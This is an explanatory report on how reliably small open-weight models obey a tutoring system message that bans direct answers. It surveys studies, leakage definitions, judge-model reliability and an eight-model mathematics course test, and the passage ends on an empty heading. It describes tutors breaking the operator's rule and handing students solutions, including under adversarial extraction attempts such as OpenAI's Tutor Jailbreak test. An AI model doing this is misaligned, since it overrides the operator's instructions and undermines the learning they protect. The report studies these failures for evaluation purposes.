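# How reliably small open-weight language models obey a system message that forbids giving students direct answers

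## Background: small tutoring models and the rule against direct answers

A tutoring chatbot is a language model that a school or university sets up to help students with their coursework. Its operator normally writes a system message, which comes before the conversation and sets rules for the model. A common rule in tutoring is that the model must guide the student without giving the direct answer (the no-answer rule). Some institutions want to run such tutors on their own computers, which generally means using a small model that anyone can download. Researchers have only begun to measure whether such models follow the rule, and whether they do so every time. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026.

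### Open-weight models and what counts as small

A language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine what text the model produces. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those numbers. Anyone with a suitable machine can then run it, whereas a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 runs only on servers that the company or its partners control. According to *NuPaD* (2026), a framework for teaching subatomic physics with AI, the weights are stored on disk as ordinary data files, and a program called an inference engine loads them on a laptop or a university workstation. The OECD's *AI openness* criticises the common label "open source" for such models as imprecise, since a developer can release the weights while keeping the training data or the code private. By the OECD's count,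 more than half of the general-purpose models offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight.

Small language models have no agreed size limit. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) finds published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, as well as definitions that require only a usable speed on consumer hardware. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, uses a hardware-based definition and says that most models under 10 billion parameters met it as of 2025. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets the limit at about 20 billion. A slightly higher limit makes sense for tutoring, so "small model" here means one that has up to about 35 billion parameters, most often 4 to 14 billion, and runs on a single consumer or institutional graphics card.

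The limit comes mostly from memory. If each parameter takes one byte, as *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) explains, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 gigabytes, far more than a typical consumer device has. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes and one with 35 billion needs about 35, or half as much if the operator compresses each parameter to four bits. Speed can become a limit before memory does. *Bridging the Digital Divide* found that very few pairings of model and device produced more than ten tokens (word fragments) a second once the model had more than 4 billion parameters. A school that wants a larger model will probably need a dedicated graphics card.

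### Why schools run the models themselves

Privacy is the most common reason given for using local models. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) cites two laws, FERPA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, and the risk of leaks when an institution sends student data to a third party. Local models avoid that transfer. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) goes further, with each student running a separate model on a personal device so that the data never leave it.

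A related motive is control over the tutor's materials and model. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor with a separate collection of materials for each course offering, where the instructor decides what the tutor may draw on. An operator who holds the weights also decides when the model changes. This matters for reliability because a test of how well a tutor keeps its rules is much less useful if the vendor swaps the model a month later.

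Small local models may save a school less money than their low serving costs suggest. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. But a school that buys a commercial service pays the vendor's price, which can be low. Harvard's programming course CS50, whose tutor runs on a commercial model, paid an average of $1.50 per student per year (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Improving AI in CS50*). That average covers about 211,000 students, most of them online, and many may have used the tutor very little. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* does not measure electricity or staff time and does not claim that its system is cheaper than the cloud. Local machines can also fail under load just before a deadline, according to *Rubric-Based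 Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models*.

The University of California San Diego runs open-weight models on its own infrastructure under a program called TritonAI, according to Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026). KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's community colleges and the University of California are discussing expanding such alternatives while still working with commercial providers.

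### What the model reads, and where chance comes in

A chat program gives every message one of three roles. *CS50 Educator Workshop* (Malan, Liu and Zhao, 2025) defines the system message as guidelines for behaviour, user messages as the student's questions, and assistant messages as the model's replies. The model keeps no memory between turns, so each time the student writes, the program resends the entire history with the system message at the top, and a chat template joins the messages into a single string. The no-answer rule is therefore a sentence or two in a text that grows with the conversation. Nothing else stops a reply that breaks the rule unless the operator builds a separate check.

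A language model's reply depends partly on chance. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a number called the temperature, so a lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the one that begins a hint scores one point higher than the one that begins a full solution. The model would begin a hint about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 92% of the time at 0.4. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala, 2025) used a temperature of 0.4 to test eight small models in a university mathematics course. Even at that temperature, the same question can produce a hint one time and a worked solution the next.

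Many tutors also use retrieval, in which software splits the course material into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the student's question, and adds them to the model's input. The CS50 tutor, for instance, searches lecture captions in 30-second segments. Retrieval helps the tutor stick to what the course teaches, but it also surrounds the rule with more text, some of which may be worked examples.

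### Where the rule comes from

Much of the current wording goes back to CS50. In summer 2023 the course staff banned ChatGPT and similar tools, which would complete an assignment for anyone who pasted it in, and built their own tutor on GPT-4. They called it the duck, after programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck. *Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes its "pedagogical guardrails", which were meant to make it lead students towards a solution as a good teacher would. About 70 summer students tried it first, and by December 2023 it had more than 50,000 users.

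The CS50 duck's system message casts the model as a friendly teaching assistant and a rubber duck, restricts it to computer science, and cites academic honesty as the reason for the rule "Do not provide full answers to problem sets". Katharakis and colleagues modelled their system message on this one, but their rule, "You must not give direct answers", is a good deal broader. It could cover any question a student might ask, including a request for a definition, whereas the CS50 rule protects only graded assignments. Other tutors have looser rules. According to The Hechinger Report, Harvard's physics tutor PS2 Pal had instructions to give away one step at a time and never the full solution in a single message. A reply that gives away one step would follow that rule but could well break the mathematics tutor's rule against direct answers.

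The case for withholding answers rests on learning as well as honesty, and the argument from learning is older than chatbots. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, traces it through decades of tutoring research, in which feedback that merely reveals the answer ranks among the least effective kinds.

### A randomised study of guarded and unguarded tutors

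*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this idea with a chatbot. The study took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

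The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in what students used during the practice period. The first group had course books and notes. The second had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, with a short message that told the model to help the student solve the problem. The third had the same interface with a guarded system message. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
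|---|---|---|
| Books and notes (average score) | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Unguarded GPT-4 (difference) | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Guarded GPT-4 (difference) | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (not significant) |

Students who used the guarded tutor did about as well on the exam as those who had no AI, so the guarded tutor removed the loss but did not produce a gain. The estimate has a standard error of 0.013, so the true effect could plausibly range from lowering scores by about 9% of the control group's average to raising them by about 7%.

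Bastani and colleagues favour the explanation that the unguarded group did worse because students copied the tutor's answers and learned little from them. In the chat logs, students most often asked the unguarded tutor for the answer, which fits this explanation. The tutor could also have misled students, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. However, its logical errors lowered scores on the practice problems but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, which is hard to explain if students were absorbing its reasoning.

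However, the trial does not isolate the effect of the no-answer rule. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both messages. The guarded tutor's message forbids the full solution ("in no circumstances") and tells the model to ask for the student's own work before helping. It also contains the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and teachers' notes on how to respond to them. These notes probably account for a good part of the jump in practice scores. Given the evidence of copying, withholding answers probably mattered for the exam, but confirming this would take a trial that added only the rule. The experiment also did not vary how often the guarded tutor broke the rule, so it does not show how much rule-breaking a class can tolerate. GPT-4 was among the largest models of its day, much too large to fit on one graphics card.

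### Why obedience is in doubt

Any benefit from the rule depends on the model obeying it, and the way chat models are trained may make that difficult. In the final stage of training, developers train them to give replies that people rate as helpful, and most people who type in a mathematics problem want the solution. Lane and Kageler (2026), in *CSTutorBench*, a benchmark of small models as programming tutors for middle schools, use the term "helpfulness compulsion" for a model's tendency to solve the student's problem despite an instruction to withhold the answer. They suspect that this kind of training strengthens the tendency, which seems plausible, but their benchmark measures behaviour and cannot show the cause.

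Developers also train models to refuse requests for content that they should not produce for anyone. That training may not carry over to tutoring, where the model has to withhold something harmless that it would write out freely in another conversation. Pisan uses the term "refusal-under-knowledge" for this situation, in which a frustrated student who knows the tutor has the answer asks for it directly, and the tutor must decline while remaining useful. Pisan considers prompt instructions necessary but not sufficient for this, and his own tutor for data-structures courses enforces the rule with separate software.

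Developers also train chat models to follow system messages, and a model given a rule against direct answers will often comply. But when a student wants the answer, this training conflicts with the model's training to answer users' questions, and nobody can tell from the rule's wording whether the model will obey it.

The duck's instructions told it not to write code solutions for students, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues found blocks of code in 22% of replies and 48% of conversations across 10 million messages. The share of replies containing code blocks rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, though students and assignments may have changed over the same period. These figures are only a rough sign of how often the duck broke its rule, because a block of code need not be a solution and a reply can give a solution away in plain prose. The team blames "instruction dilution",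 meaning that the model fails to follow individual instructions in a long system message, which in the duck's case was nearly 1,000 tokens.

If a large commercial model breaks the rule this often in the course that popularised it, a school has little reason to assume that a small model will do better. The school needs to know how often the small model obeys the rule and how repeatable that result is, since a model that gave a hint once may give the solution when the same question is repeated or comes later in the conversation. It also needs to know whether pressure from the student, the choice of model, or the way the operator words and places the rule changes the outcome.

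## What counts as a direct answer, and who decides

A tutor's compliance rate is the share of its replies, or of its whole conversations, that follow the rule against giving direct answers. Someone has to decide which replies break the rule, and researchers use different criteria.

### One question, five replies

Katharakis and colleagues checked whether their models kept the rule by asking for help finding the null space of a matrix, which is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. As a small made-up example, suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). A vector (x, y) is in its null space if x + 2y = 0 and 2x + 4y = 0. The second equation is twice the first, so the only condition is x = −2y, and the null space consists of all multiples of (−2, 1).

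A student who asks a tutor for this null space might get any of these replies:

- A question back: "What has to be true of a vector for it to lie in the null space?"
- An outline of steps without numbers: row-reduce the matrix, write down the equations that remain, choose a free variable, and express the other variable in terms of it.
- The row-reduced matrix: the tutor subtracts twice the first row from the second, shows the result, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and leaves the rest to the student.
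- The same method on another matrix: the tutor solves the problem for rows (1, 3) and (2, 6), arrives at (−3, 1), and tells the student to do likewise.
- The full solution, ending in (−2, 1).

Hardly anyone would object to the reply that asks a question back, and the full solution plainly breaks the rule. The replies in between are harder to judge. The outline gives away the method, which may be what a first course in linear algebra is trying to teach. The row-reduced matrix contains the only real calculation in the problem. The solved example leaves the student little to do except change the numbers.

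### The definitions in use

Katharakis and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it offered guidance instead of the full solution. Tutor Jailbreak, a test at OpenAI, has a similar definition. The test appears in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a dataset for training models to put the operator's instructions above the user's. The operator's message contains the secret answer to a mathematics question, and the user tries to extract it. A reply that gives hints but not the final answer does not count as a violation.

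The third definition comes from *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026), which measured how often tutors gave the answer to students who were trying to get it. Most of the problems were school word problems with a single number as the answer. The system message told the tutor never to include that number "in any form", and a conversation counted as answer leakage once the tutor disclosed it.

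Under this definition, a tutor can do most of a student's work without leaking the answer. In one transcript, a man catches 8 fish in the first round, 12 more than that in the second, and 60% more than the second in the third. The student works out that the second round is 20 fish and then asks for the total. The tutor, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, supplies the 32 fish of the third round, writes out 8 + 20 + 32, and asks the student to add. That reply does not count as a leak, but the tutor's next one does, because it gives the total, 60. In another conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer was a whole number between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as a leak either, because the reply never stated the answer outright, although 10 is the only whole number that fits the usual meaning of "between".

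Lane and Kageler's benchmark, CSTutorBench, uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. On each of eight debugging questions, a reply earns 0, 1 or 2 points for "hint not solution", meaning that it guides the student towards the answer without giving it away. They attribute one model's near-zero score to its habit of completing the student's next steps, so giving the row-reduced matrix would probably lose at least a point. The scale records partial disclosure, but its totals are not compliance rates. A model with half the points may have given a perfect hint half the time and the full solution the rest, or it may have given away a little every time.

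*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), another EPFL group's test of whether tutors treat students from different backgrounds alike, uses a much stricter definition. It counts a reply as leakage if it states even part of the final answer or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive. Equivalent forms also count, so a tutor that writes "20 + 4" for 2 × 12 has leaked. The row-reduced matrix clearly counts as leakage under this definition. The outline of steps might too, since the rubric also covers any "reasoning link" that the student should have found alone, and the scorer is instructed to choose leakage when in doubt.

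None of these definitions directly addresses the solved example on another matrix. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) does, by considering what the student could work out after reading the reply. Its software records the values and methods a tutor has already shown a student. It blocks a reply if the final answer would then follow, or if the student could derive more than a set share of the steps, normally half. A worked example with different numbers shows every method the original problem needs, so the software blocks it. Checks that looked only for the original problem's values let all such examples through. Not everyone would call this a leak. As Muttineni and colleagues note, another 2026 proposal, by Nizam Kadir, explicitly permits such examples. Many teachers also work through a parallel problem on the board before setting the homework.

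The table applies the six definitions to the five replies. None of the researchers scored this example, so the entries are interpretations of their published wording.

| Definition | Question back | Outline of steps | Row-reduced matrix | Another matrix solved | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katharakis and colleagues | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Guo and colleagues | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
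| Zhao and colleagues (leakage study) | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Lane and Kageler (points out of 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| *EduFair-Bench* | passes | unclear | fails | unclear | fails |
| Muttineni and colleagues | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |

A tutor that always does the row reduction and then stops would have a compliance rate of 100% under four of these definitions and zero under *EduFair-Bench*. Compliance rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies share a definition. A rate from a study with a lenient definition is best read as an upper limit on how often the student was left to do the work.

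The measured breach rate also depends on whether a study counts replies or conversations. Katharakis and colleagues counted replies, whereas the leakage study counted conversations, each of which gives the tutor many chances to break the rule. If a tutor broke the rule in 5% of its replies, independently each time, about 40% of its ten-reply conversations would contain a breach.

Students can sometimes get the answer as effectively by guessing as by asking for it. In *SAFETUTORS*, a benchmark of harmful tutoring, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" In their view, a safe tutor would have the student substitute 2 into the equation, which gives 11, not 20. An unsafe tutor would say that x is 5 and show the derivation, which would fail under every definition in the table. Hazra and colleagues do not discuss a plain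 "no", which reveals almost nothing and probably passes under every definition. But a student who then tries 3, 4 and 5 will soon have the answer, confirmed by the tutor. Even *EduFair-Bench* does not count confirming something the student has already said as leakage.

### When the rule itself is unclear

Some disagreement about what counts as a breach comes from the system message itself. In theirs, Katharakis and colleagues ask for "brief, concise answers with clear steps" and forbid direct answers in the next sentence. The full solution to the null-space problem has concise, clear steps but is a direct answer. The reply that asks the student a question respects the ban but contains no steps. Of the five replies, the outline fits both instructions best.

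The team later put a fixed reminder before every student question, asking the model to guide the student "by outlining the steps I should follow". This favours the outline and removes most of the conflict. Before that change, a model that wrote out a worked solution may have been following one half of its instructions and breaking the other, so the system message itself could have caused some of the failures the team recorded.

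The scope of the rule was also unclear. The main evaluation had 29 questions from course assignments and 21 theoretical ones, such as what conditions guarantee that a system of linear equations has a unique solution. A successful reply to an assignment question gave step-by-step guidance without the solution, but a successful reply to a theoretical question was an accurate and thorough answer. The system message's ban on direct answers had no exception for theory, so a model that took the ban literally and responded to a theoretical question with a hint would probably have lost credit.

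*EduFair-Bench* has a different problem. Its system message tells the tutor not to "simply give away the answer", but also lists situations in which the tutor should end the conversation, including when it has stated the final answer. One reasonable reading is that the tutor may state the answer after enough guidance. The message in the leakage study leaves much less room for this reading, because it names the number that the tutor must not reveal and repeats the ban several times.

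The meaning of a low compliance rate depends on how clear the instruction is. If it is clear, a breach suggests that the model did not follow it. If it is ambiguous, the model may have followed a reading that the operator did not intend, which the operator can fix by rewriting a sentence.

### How far to trust the scorers

Even a clear definition has to be applied to each reply, and Katharakis and colleagues did this by hand. Their main evaluation covered nine models, 50 questions and ten runs, or about 4,500 replies. They report neither a second independent rater nor any measure of agreement. People who know the subject are probably good at telling a full solution from a hint, but two careful readers could disagree about a reply like the row-reduced matrix. Without a second rater, there is no way to know how often they would have disagreed.

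Most other studies use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's replies. Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people, but the raw percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. Suppose that 90% of replies keep the rule and a judge approves 90% of replies at random. Its verdicts will match the human ones 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A judge that agreed with people on 90% of these replies would have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge.

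The leakage study first used a simple filter to search each reply for the digits of the final answer. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, then classified whether each flagged reply actually gave the answer away. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators and found an average kappa of 0.88 for the students' messages and 0.81 for the tutors', on 30 examples each.

Those values are high, but 30 examples is very few. If half of the tutor examples contained a leak, a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to about three disagreements in 30, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the judge's instructions until the agreement was high. If they did so using the same examples, the reported agreement is inflated.

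The filter would miss an answer spelled out in words, and the judge would then never see the reply. It suits word problems with a single number as the answer, but it would be of little use for the null space problem, because the digits 1 and 2 already appear in the matrix and nearly every reply would trigger it. For programming tasks, the team used a more objective check. They ran the tutor's code against the official tests and counted a leak only if the code worked. This removes the judge's opinion but overlooks a nearly complete program with one mistake.

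*EduFair-Bench* put more work into its human labels. Three education researchers refined the rubric over four workshops and then independently labelled 180 tutor turns. Their agreement with one another on leakage was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle several raters. The judge's agreement with them was 0.87. Agreement was lower on whether the tutor had guided the student through a useful next step, at 0.81 among the researchers and 0.79 between them and the judge, so it seems to be easier to agree that a tutor gave something away than that it taught well. The researchers had developed the rubric on the same 180 turns, so people new to it would probably agree less.

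The worst result for a judge model comes from CSTutorBench, where Lane and Kageler first tried small models as judges. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave a Gemma model's replies 91 to 96% of the available points, while a human rater gave the same replies 61%. These scores cover all the criteria, including tone and vocabulary, so they do not show how lenient Phi-4 was about disclosed answers. But an error of at least 30 percentage points is too large to ignore. A school that keeps student data on its own machines would want a local judge too, and a lenient one could miss that a tutor is disclosing answers.

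Lane and Kageler settled on a much larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. After four rounds of revision, its overall scores were within 7 points of the human ones for three of the four models they checked, and the gap was larger for the fourth. A human reviewer then checked all the judge's scores. Because the reviewer saw each score before correcting it, Lane and Kageler warn that the final figures may have stayed too close to the judge's. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on data labelling in education research, lends this worry some support, citing evidence that people become less accurate when they see a model's label first and the label is wrong. The hint score is based on only 16 points per model, so a single point of disagreement moves it by about six percentage points.

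Small differences between models in any of these studies could therefore come from the scoring alone. Scoring alone is much less likely to explain a large gap, such as that between a model that nearly always gives the solution and one that rarely does.

### Keeping the rule and tutoring well

A model that refused every request would comply perfectly under the leakage study's definition, because it would never give a direct answer, but it would be useless as a tutor. Katharakis and colleagues and Lane and Kageler partly avoid this problem because their definitions also require the model to offer guidance, which a bare refusal does not do.

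Guo and colleagues treat refusal as a shortcut that a model can learn in training. If every training example that mentions a password rewards the model for keeping it secret, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a password. They therefore test separately with harmless cases, in which the operator states that the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. The equivalent for a tutor would be a student asking what "null space" means or when the assignment is due. CSTutorBench has two conceptual questions of this type, for which a clear, direct explanation earns the points. Muttineni and colleagues instead report, next to every leak rate, how many problems a simulated honest student finished.

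A tutor can also follow the rule without refusing to help and still give too much or too little help. An outline of the steps and a question back to the student both comply with the rule. But the outline takes away work that a student who has just solved three null-space problems could have done alone, and the question may not help a student who has never seen the term "null space" at all.

TutorMoments, a benchmark from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners, is about when a tutor should give support and when it should hold back. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues argue that most existing benchmarks either always reward holding back or always reward giving support, whatever the student needs at that point.

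The researchers started from 462 transcripts of one-to-one mathematics tutoring with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers read 122 of them and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making the task easier ("scaffolding") and asking the student for harder thinking ("pushing for rigor"). The test used 260 moments that most of the teachers thought called for scaffolding and 260 that most thought called for rigor. A model read the real conversation up to that moment and took over as the tutor for three turns, while another model played the student. A third model judged whether the tutor had done what most of the teachers thought the moment called for, and whether it had over-helped by making the task easier than necessary.

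Each of seven models did this twice, with different instructions. One set just told the model to use what it knew about great tutoring. The other explained the trade-off between helping, over-helping and challenging the student. Each score in the table is the share of moments that the tutor handled well, with the plain instructions first and the fuller ones second.

| Tutor | Scaffolded when needed | Pushed when the student was ready | Avoided over-helping |
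|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 → 0.858 | 0.208 → 0.831 | 0.462 → 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 → 0.831 | 0.085 → 0.792 | 0.437 → 0.913 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 → 0.712 | 0.088 → 0.492 | 0.379 → 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 → 0.896 | 0.223 → 0.712 | 0.546 → 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.646 | 0.598 → 0.817 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.269 → 0.773 | 0.046 → 0.531 | 0.173 → 0.665 |
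| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.181 → 0.738 | 0.023 → 0.404 | 0.188 → 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

With the plain instructions, five of the seven models over-helped in more than half of the moments, and none pushed the student in even a quarter of the moments that called for it. Instructions that spelled out the trade-off raised every score, often by a lot. The human tutors' scores are not a fair baseline. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a plain-language summary of the project, explains that the teachers were looking for moments that could have gone better, so the human tutors appear at their weakest.

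The higher scores may overstate how well the models adapted to the student, because a tutor could earn credit in both types of situation by always giving some support and always asking for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how differently each tutor behaved in the two situations. With the fuller instructions, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing students quadrupled, but this difference hardly changed, so the model may have been asking for explanations regardless of the situation.

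The scoring is also less reliable here than in the leakage studies. When several teachers judged the same moment, they all agreed about 68% of the time on whether it called for support and 63% of the time on whether it called for a push. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 55% of the pushes that teachers had described. A Claude model also played the student, and with the fuller instructions the two Claude tutors ranked first and second at pushing students and at avoiding over-helping. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may favour their own outputs, so the ranking deserves some caution. The measured effect of the instructions is more reliable because it compares each model with itself. None of the seven models is a small open-weight model. No real students took part, so it is still unknown whether the better-scoring tutors would teach more.

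A flat rule makes sense in some settings, although the objection behind TutorMoments is a good one for practice and revision. Zhao and colleagues accept that an ideal tutor would judge when to reveal an answer, but they restrict their study to situations where full disclosure is unwelcome, such as homework and assessments that allow only limited help. When work counts towards a grade, a student's need for the answer does not justify giving it. The teachers' disagreements suggest that a flat rule is also much easier to check.

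A school could limit the rule to graded work, as CS50 did by protecting only its problem sets, and let the tutor answer freely on other work. But a null-space problem looks the same whether it comes from a textbook or from this week's assignment, so the operator would have to tell the tutor which problems are graded.

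## A test of eight small models in a university mathematics course

The null-space problem comes from a study by Katharakis and colleagues, the most directly relevant one on small tutoring models in a university. They built the same tutor with eight open-weight models, and with GPT-4o for comparison, for a graduate course in linear algebra and statistics at a Scandinavian university. They tested the no-answer rule on the null-space problem and, separately, on 29 questions from the course's assignments. Most of the models that did best on one test did not do best on the other.

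### The tutor and the models

The course material consisted of 726 lecture slides and some other readings. The team converted the slides to text, had GPT-4o mini describe the images, and stored everything in a database. To find the passages closest in meaning to a student's question, the software uses an OpenAI model to turn both the passages and the question into lists of numbers. So although the small models ran on local machines, students' questions would presumably still have reached OpenAI. A school that wants local models for privacy would have to change this.

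The system message forbids direct answers, limits the tutor to the course's subjects and administration, and tells it to encourage critical thinking. It contains no example of an acceptable reply.

The team used the smallest version of each model family that could answer questions about the course satisfactorily. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral had 7 billion parameters, LLaMA 3.1 and IBM's Granite 3.3 had 8 billion, Gemma 3 had 12 billion, and Phi-4 and Qwen 3 had 14 billion. All ran at a temperature of 0.4, but the team left the other settings that control the random choice of words at each model's default. For instance, Gemma 3 chose only among the most likely tokens that together made up 60% of the probability, while LLaMA 3.1 could also choose less likely ones. A narrower choice makes replies more alike from run to run, so the settings may explain some of the differences between models. They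 probably do not explain most of them, because LLaMA 4 Scout had the same 60% limit as Gemma 3 and did far worse.

LLaMA 4 Scout is also the only large model among the eight. The paper gives its size as 17 billion parameters, but that is only the number the model uses for any one token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) puts the total at 109 billion. Scout has a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. This saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all the parts in memory. The team downloaded Scout through Ollama, a service for running models locally. Ollama's *llama4:scout* page lists a 67-gigabyte file, even with the parameters compressed to about four bits each, and an ordinary consumer graphics card holds far less. Katharakis and colleagues write that models above 17 billion parameters were too large for their hardware, so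 they may have mistaken the 17 billion for Scout's total.

### Six runs on the null-space problem

The team began with a simple design and planned to improve it until at least half the models responded properly to more than half the questions. A proper response had to fit the system message, the earlier conversation and the retrieved material. They checked this with three tasks. One named the course's instructor and asked who that person was, to see whether the model would find the details in the slides. Another asked what an eigenvalue is and then "What is its relation to machine learning?", to see whether the model remembered what "its" referred to. The third, the null-space problem, tested whether the model obeyed the rule against giving direct answers.

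The team ran each model through the tasks six times, in a different order each time, and counted how often it obeyed the rule on the null-space problem. Mistral and Qwen 3 obeyed it in five of the six runs, as did GPT-4o. Granite 3.3 obeyed it in four, and LLaMA 3.1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 in three each. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed it once, and LLaMA 4 Scout never did.

The results meet the target if the three tasks are counted together, because six of the eight open models responded properly more than half the time. The six include DeepSeek-R1, which had 10 proper responses out of 18 but gave away the null-space solution in five runs. If a model must respond properly more than half the time on each task, only Mistral, Qwen 3 and Granite 3.3 qualify, and the design misses the target. The team concluded that the tutor was ready for the larger evaluation.

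### Ten runs on 29 assignment questions

In the larger evaluation, each model answered the 29 assignment questions ten times, for a total of 290 replies per model. Each model also answered the 21 theory questions ten times, and these called for a full answer instead of guidance. The table shows these results alongside those of the null-space test. The percentages are calculated from the per-run averages in the paper.

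| Model | Null-space problem (runs out of 6) | Assignment questions (average out of 29) | Theory questions (average out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 3 (50%) | 27.9 (96%) | 10.0 (48%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 (83%) | 27.1 (93%) | about 20.6 (98%) |
| Granite 3.3 | 4 (67%) | 26.2 (90%) | 14.1 (67%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3 (50%) | 22.9 (79%) | 16.3 (78%) |
| Phi-4 | 3 (50%) | 18.4 (63%) | 20.6 (98%) |
| Qwen 3 | 5 (83%) | 10.0 (34%) | 16.1 (77%) |
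| Mistral | 5 (83%) | 8.2 (28%) | 15.0 (71%) |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 0 (0%) | 3.2 (11%) | 20.6 (98%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 (17%) | 2.9 (10%) | 20.6 (98%) |

Gemma 3 failed on 11 of its 290 assignment replies and GPT-4o on 19. That gap is too small to show that Gemma 3 is better, but the results do show that a model with 12 billion parameters can perform about as well as a much larger commercial one on this task. The gaps further down the table are much larger. If each of 30 students asked the tutor all 29 questions once, Gemma 3 would fail about 33 times in 870 replies and Mistral about 620 times.

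A reply could succeed only if it withheld the solution, so a model's score is the minimum rate at which it kept the rule. By the team's definition, Gemma 3 kept it at least 96% of the time and Mistral at least 28%. Mistral may have kept it much more often, because a reply also failed if it withheld the solution but guided the student badly, and the paper does not separate the two kinds of failure.

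Katharakis and colleagues report that the models invented content at an average rate of about 37% before the team added retrieval, and never afterwards. If that is right, invented content cannot explain the low scores, and the remaining possible causes are full solutions and unclear or badly reasoned guidance. But a rate of exactly zero over thousands of replies is surprising, and the paper does not explain how the team decided what counted as invented.

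The averages also don't show how the failures were distributed. Qwen 3's average of 10 could mean either that it passed the same ten questions every time and failed the other nineteen, or that it passed every question about a third of the time. A teacher could work around the first pattern by keeping the failed questions away from the tutor, but could do little about the second.

### Why the two tests disagree

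A school that chose its tutor by the null-space test would have picked Mistral or Qwen 3, which passed about 30% of the time on the assignments. It would probably not have chosen Gemma 3. For the eight open models, the Spearman rank correlation between the null-space test and the assignments is 0.31, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

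Even this weak agreement depends on LLaMA 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1, which took the last two places in both tests. Without Scout, the correlation is about zero. Without both models, it is −0.68, so the other six rank in roughly opposite order on the two tests. Correlations from so few models are very imprecise, but these results give no sign that the null-space test can identify the better of two reasonably obedient models.

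Luck probably played some part, since six runs leave a wide margin of error around any model's true rate, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, so something else must have differed between the tests. If Gemma 3 kept the rule 96% of the time on every question, it would do so in three or fewer of six runs only about once in a thousand attempts. Mistral, with a true rate of 28%, would keep the rule in at least five of six runs less than once in a hundred attempts.

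#### The questions

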